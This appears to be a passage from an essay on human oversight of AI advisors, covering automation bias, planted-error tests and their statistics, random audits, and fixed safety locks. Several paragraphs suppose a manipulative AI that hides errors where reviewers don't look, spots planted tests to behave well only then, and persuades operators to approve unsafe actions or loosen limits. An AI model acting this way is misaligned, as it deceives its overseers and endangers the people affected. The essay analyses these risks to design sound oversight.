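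An operator also has to be willing to admit she doesn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using hard questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with AI available almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Paying them for accuracy and penalising errors made them follow the AI less and decline more often, though they still declined far less often than people without AI.

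At work, operators may have an incentive to accept an AI's recommendation, since declining it takes time and sends the case to a busy colleague. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system not harm the operator's career and that training include cases where the system is known to be wrong.

The reviewer's workload also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. Checking selectively is sensible when errors are accidental, but a manipulative advisor could put its errors where reviewers have learned not to look.

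### Planted errors

Airport security software measures screeners' vigilance by inserting images of weapons and explosives into the X-ray scans of ordinary bags. If a screener spots one, a message on her screen identifies it as a test, and if she doesn't, the software records the miss. The tests also keep her in practice, since real threats are extremely rare.

Neely proposes the same for people who oversee AI, with limits on their error rate beyond which the machine must defer. Anthropic's test, which placed a dangerous command among routine permission prompts, worked this way and revealed a weakness that a log of approvals would not have shown.

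A perfect score is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the pipeline company plants 60 unsafe proposals and the operator stops them all. If she misses a share m of such errors, her chance of catching all 60 is (1 − m)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

If an operator catches all of about 60 planted errors, she could still be missing up to about 5% of such errors, at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on her miss rate is 3 divided by the number of planted errors, so she would have to catch every one of about 300 to bring it down to 1%.

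A test with planted errors shows only how well the operator catches errors like those. Suppose the AI makes 200 unsafe proposals in real use. Half resemble the planted errors, and the operator catches 95% of them. The AI presents the other half so persuasively that the operator catches only 10%. Then 95 unsafe proposals get through, and 90 of them are of a kind the test didn't include.

To test whether operators can resist manipulation, the company would have to expose them to it, for example by having a copy of the software argue for a wrong proposal in a simulated emergency. The neurocritical care experiment was in effect a test of this kind, and the physicians made the harmful choice 49% of the time. The planted cases must also look real to the software, because if it could recognise them, it could present them plainly and use persuasion only in others.

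### Following up a random sample

Planted errors measure performance on problems the tester thought of. To check performance on other problems, an organisation can thoroughly investigate a random sample of real cases, using evidence from outside the advisor. The sample has to include refusals, because a refused action leaves no record of what it would have done. The organisation should choose the cases after the operator has decided, so that neither she nor the advisor can prepare for the check.

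Suppose the operator approves 9,500 of 10,000 reopenings and refuses 500. Investigators examine 200 cases from each group and find that 2 of the approved reopenings were unsafe (1%) and 42 of the refused ones would have been (21%). At those rates, she approved about 95 unsafe reopenings and stopped about 105, so her catch rate is about 53%.

Two cases are a weak basis for that figure. The true share of unsafe approvals could plausibly lie between 0.12% and 3.6%, which would put her catch rate between about 24% and 90%, even if the count of refusals is exact. Because unsafe approvals are rare, a more precise estimate requires a large follow-up sample. If the investigators examined 2,000 approved cases and found 20 unsafe ones, the range would narrow to roughly 42% to 64%.

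The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal to have experts audit random samples of a medical AI's work once it is on the market. Before approval, developers would also test their products with minimal supervision by clinicians, to show how safe a product is when the clinician catches few of its errors.

Follow-up audits can reveal manipulation that no operator could notice on her own. No doctor could see the effect of Practice Fusion's pain alert in her own records, but an auditor who sampled prescriptions from many practices might have found it. But an audit happens only after the valve has opened or the patient has taken the drug.

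### Limits that hold whatever the operator approves

A fixed limit blocks certain actions even if the operator approves them. For example, a mechanical lock could keep the pipeline valve shut while a pressure gauge on the far side reads below a set level. After Air France 447 crashed, the European regulator required a similar limit, software that stops the autopilot from engaging when airspeed readings are unreliable. Engineers can test such a limit without operators by sending it unsafe commands and checking that it blocks them.

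Fixed limits such as locks work against manipulation as well as error, because persuading the operator doesn't change them. Suppose a lock blocks 160 of the 200 unsafe reopenings. Even if the software has lowered the operator's catch rate to 10%, 36 get through, compared with 180 without the lock. These figures assume that the unsafe proposals stay the same, but a vendor that knew the rule could steer the operator towards unsafe reopenings that the lock allows, and the number getting through could climb back towards 180.

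Limits also block some good actions. If the lock stopped 1% of the 9,800 safe reopenings, 98 customers might lose their gas for no reason. Limits are better suited to harms that someone can define in advance, such as an overdose or a payment above a certain sum. A limit would have done little about the pain alert, because each extra prescription could look like an ordinary medical decision.

The lock has to take its reading from a gauge that the software can't alter. The rules for changing the limit matter just as much. If the operator can lower the required pressure whenever the software recommends it, the software can get around the lock by persuading her to do so.
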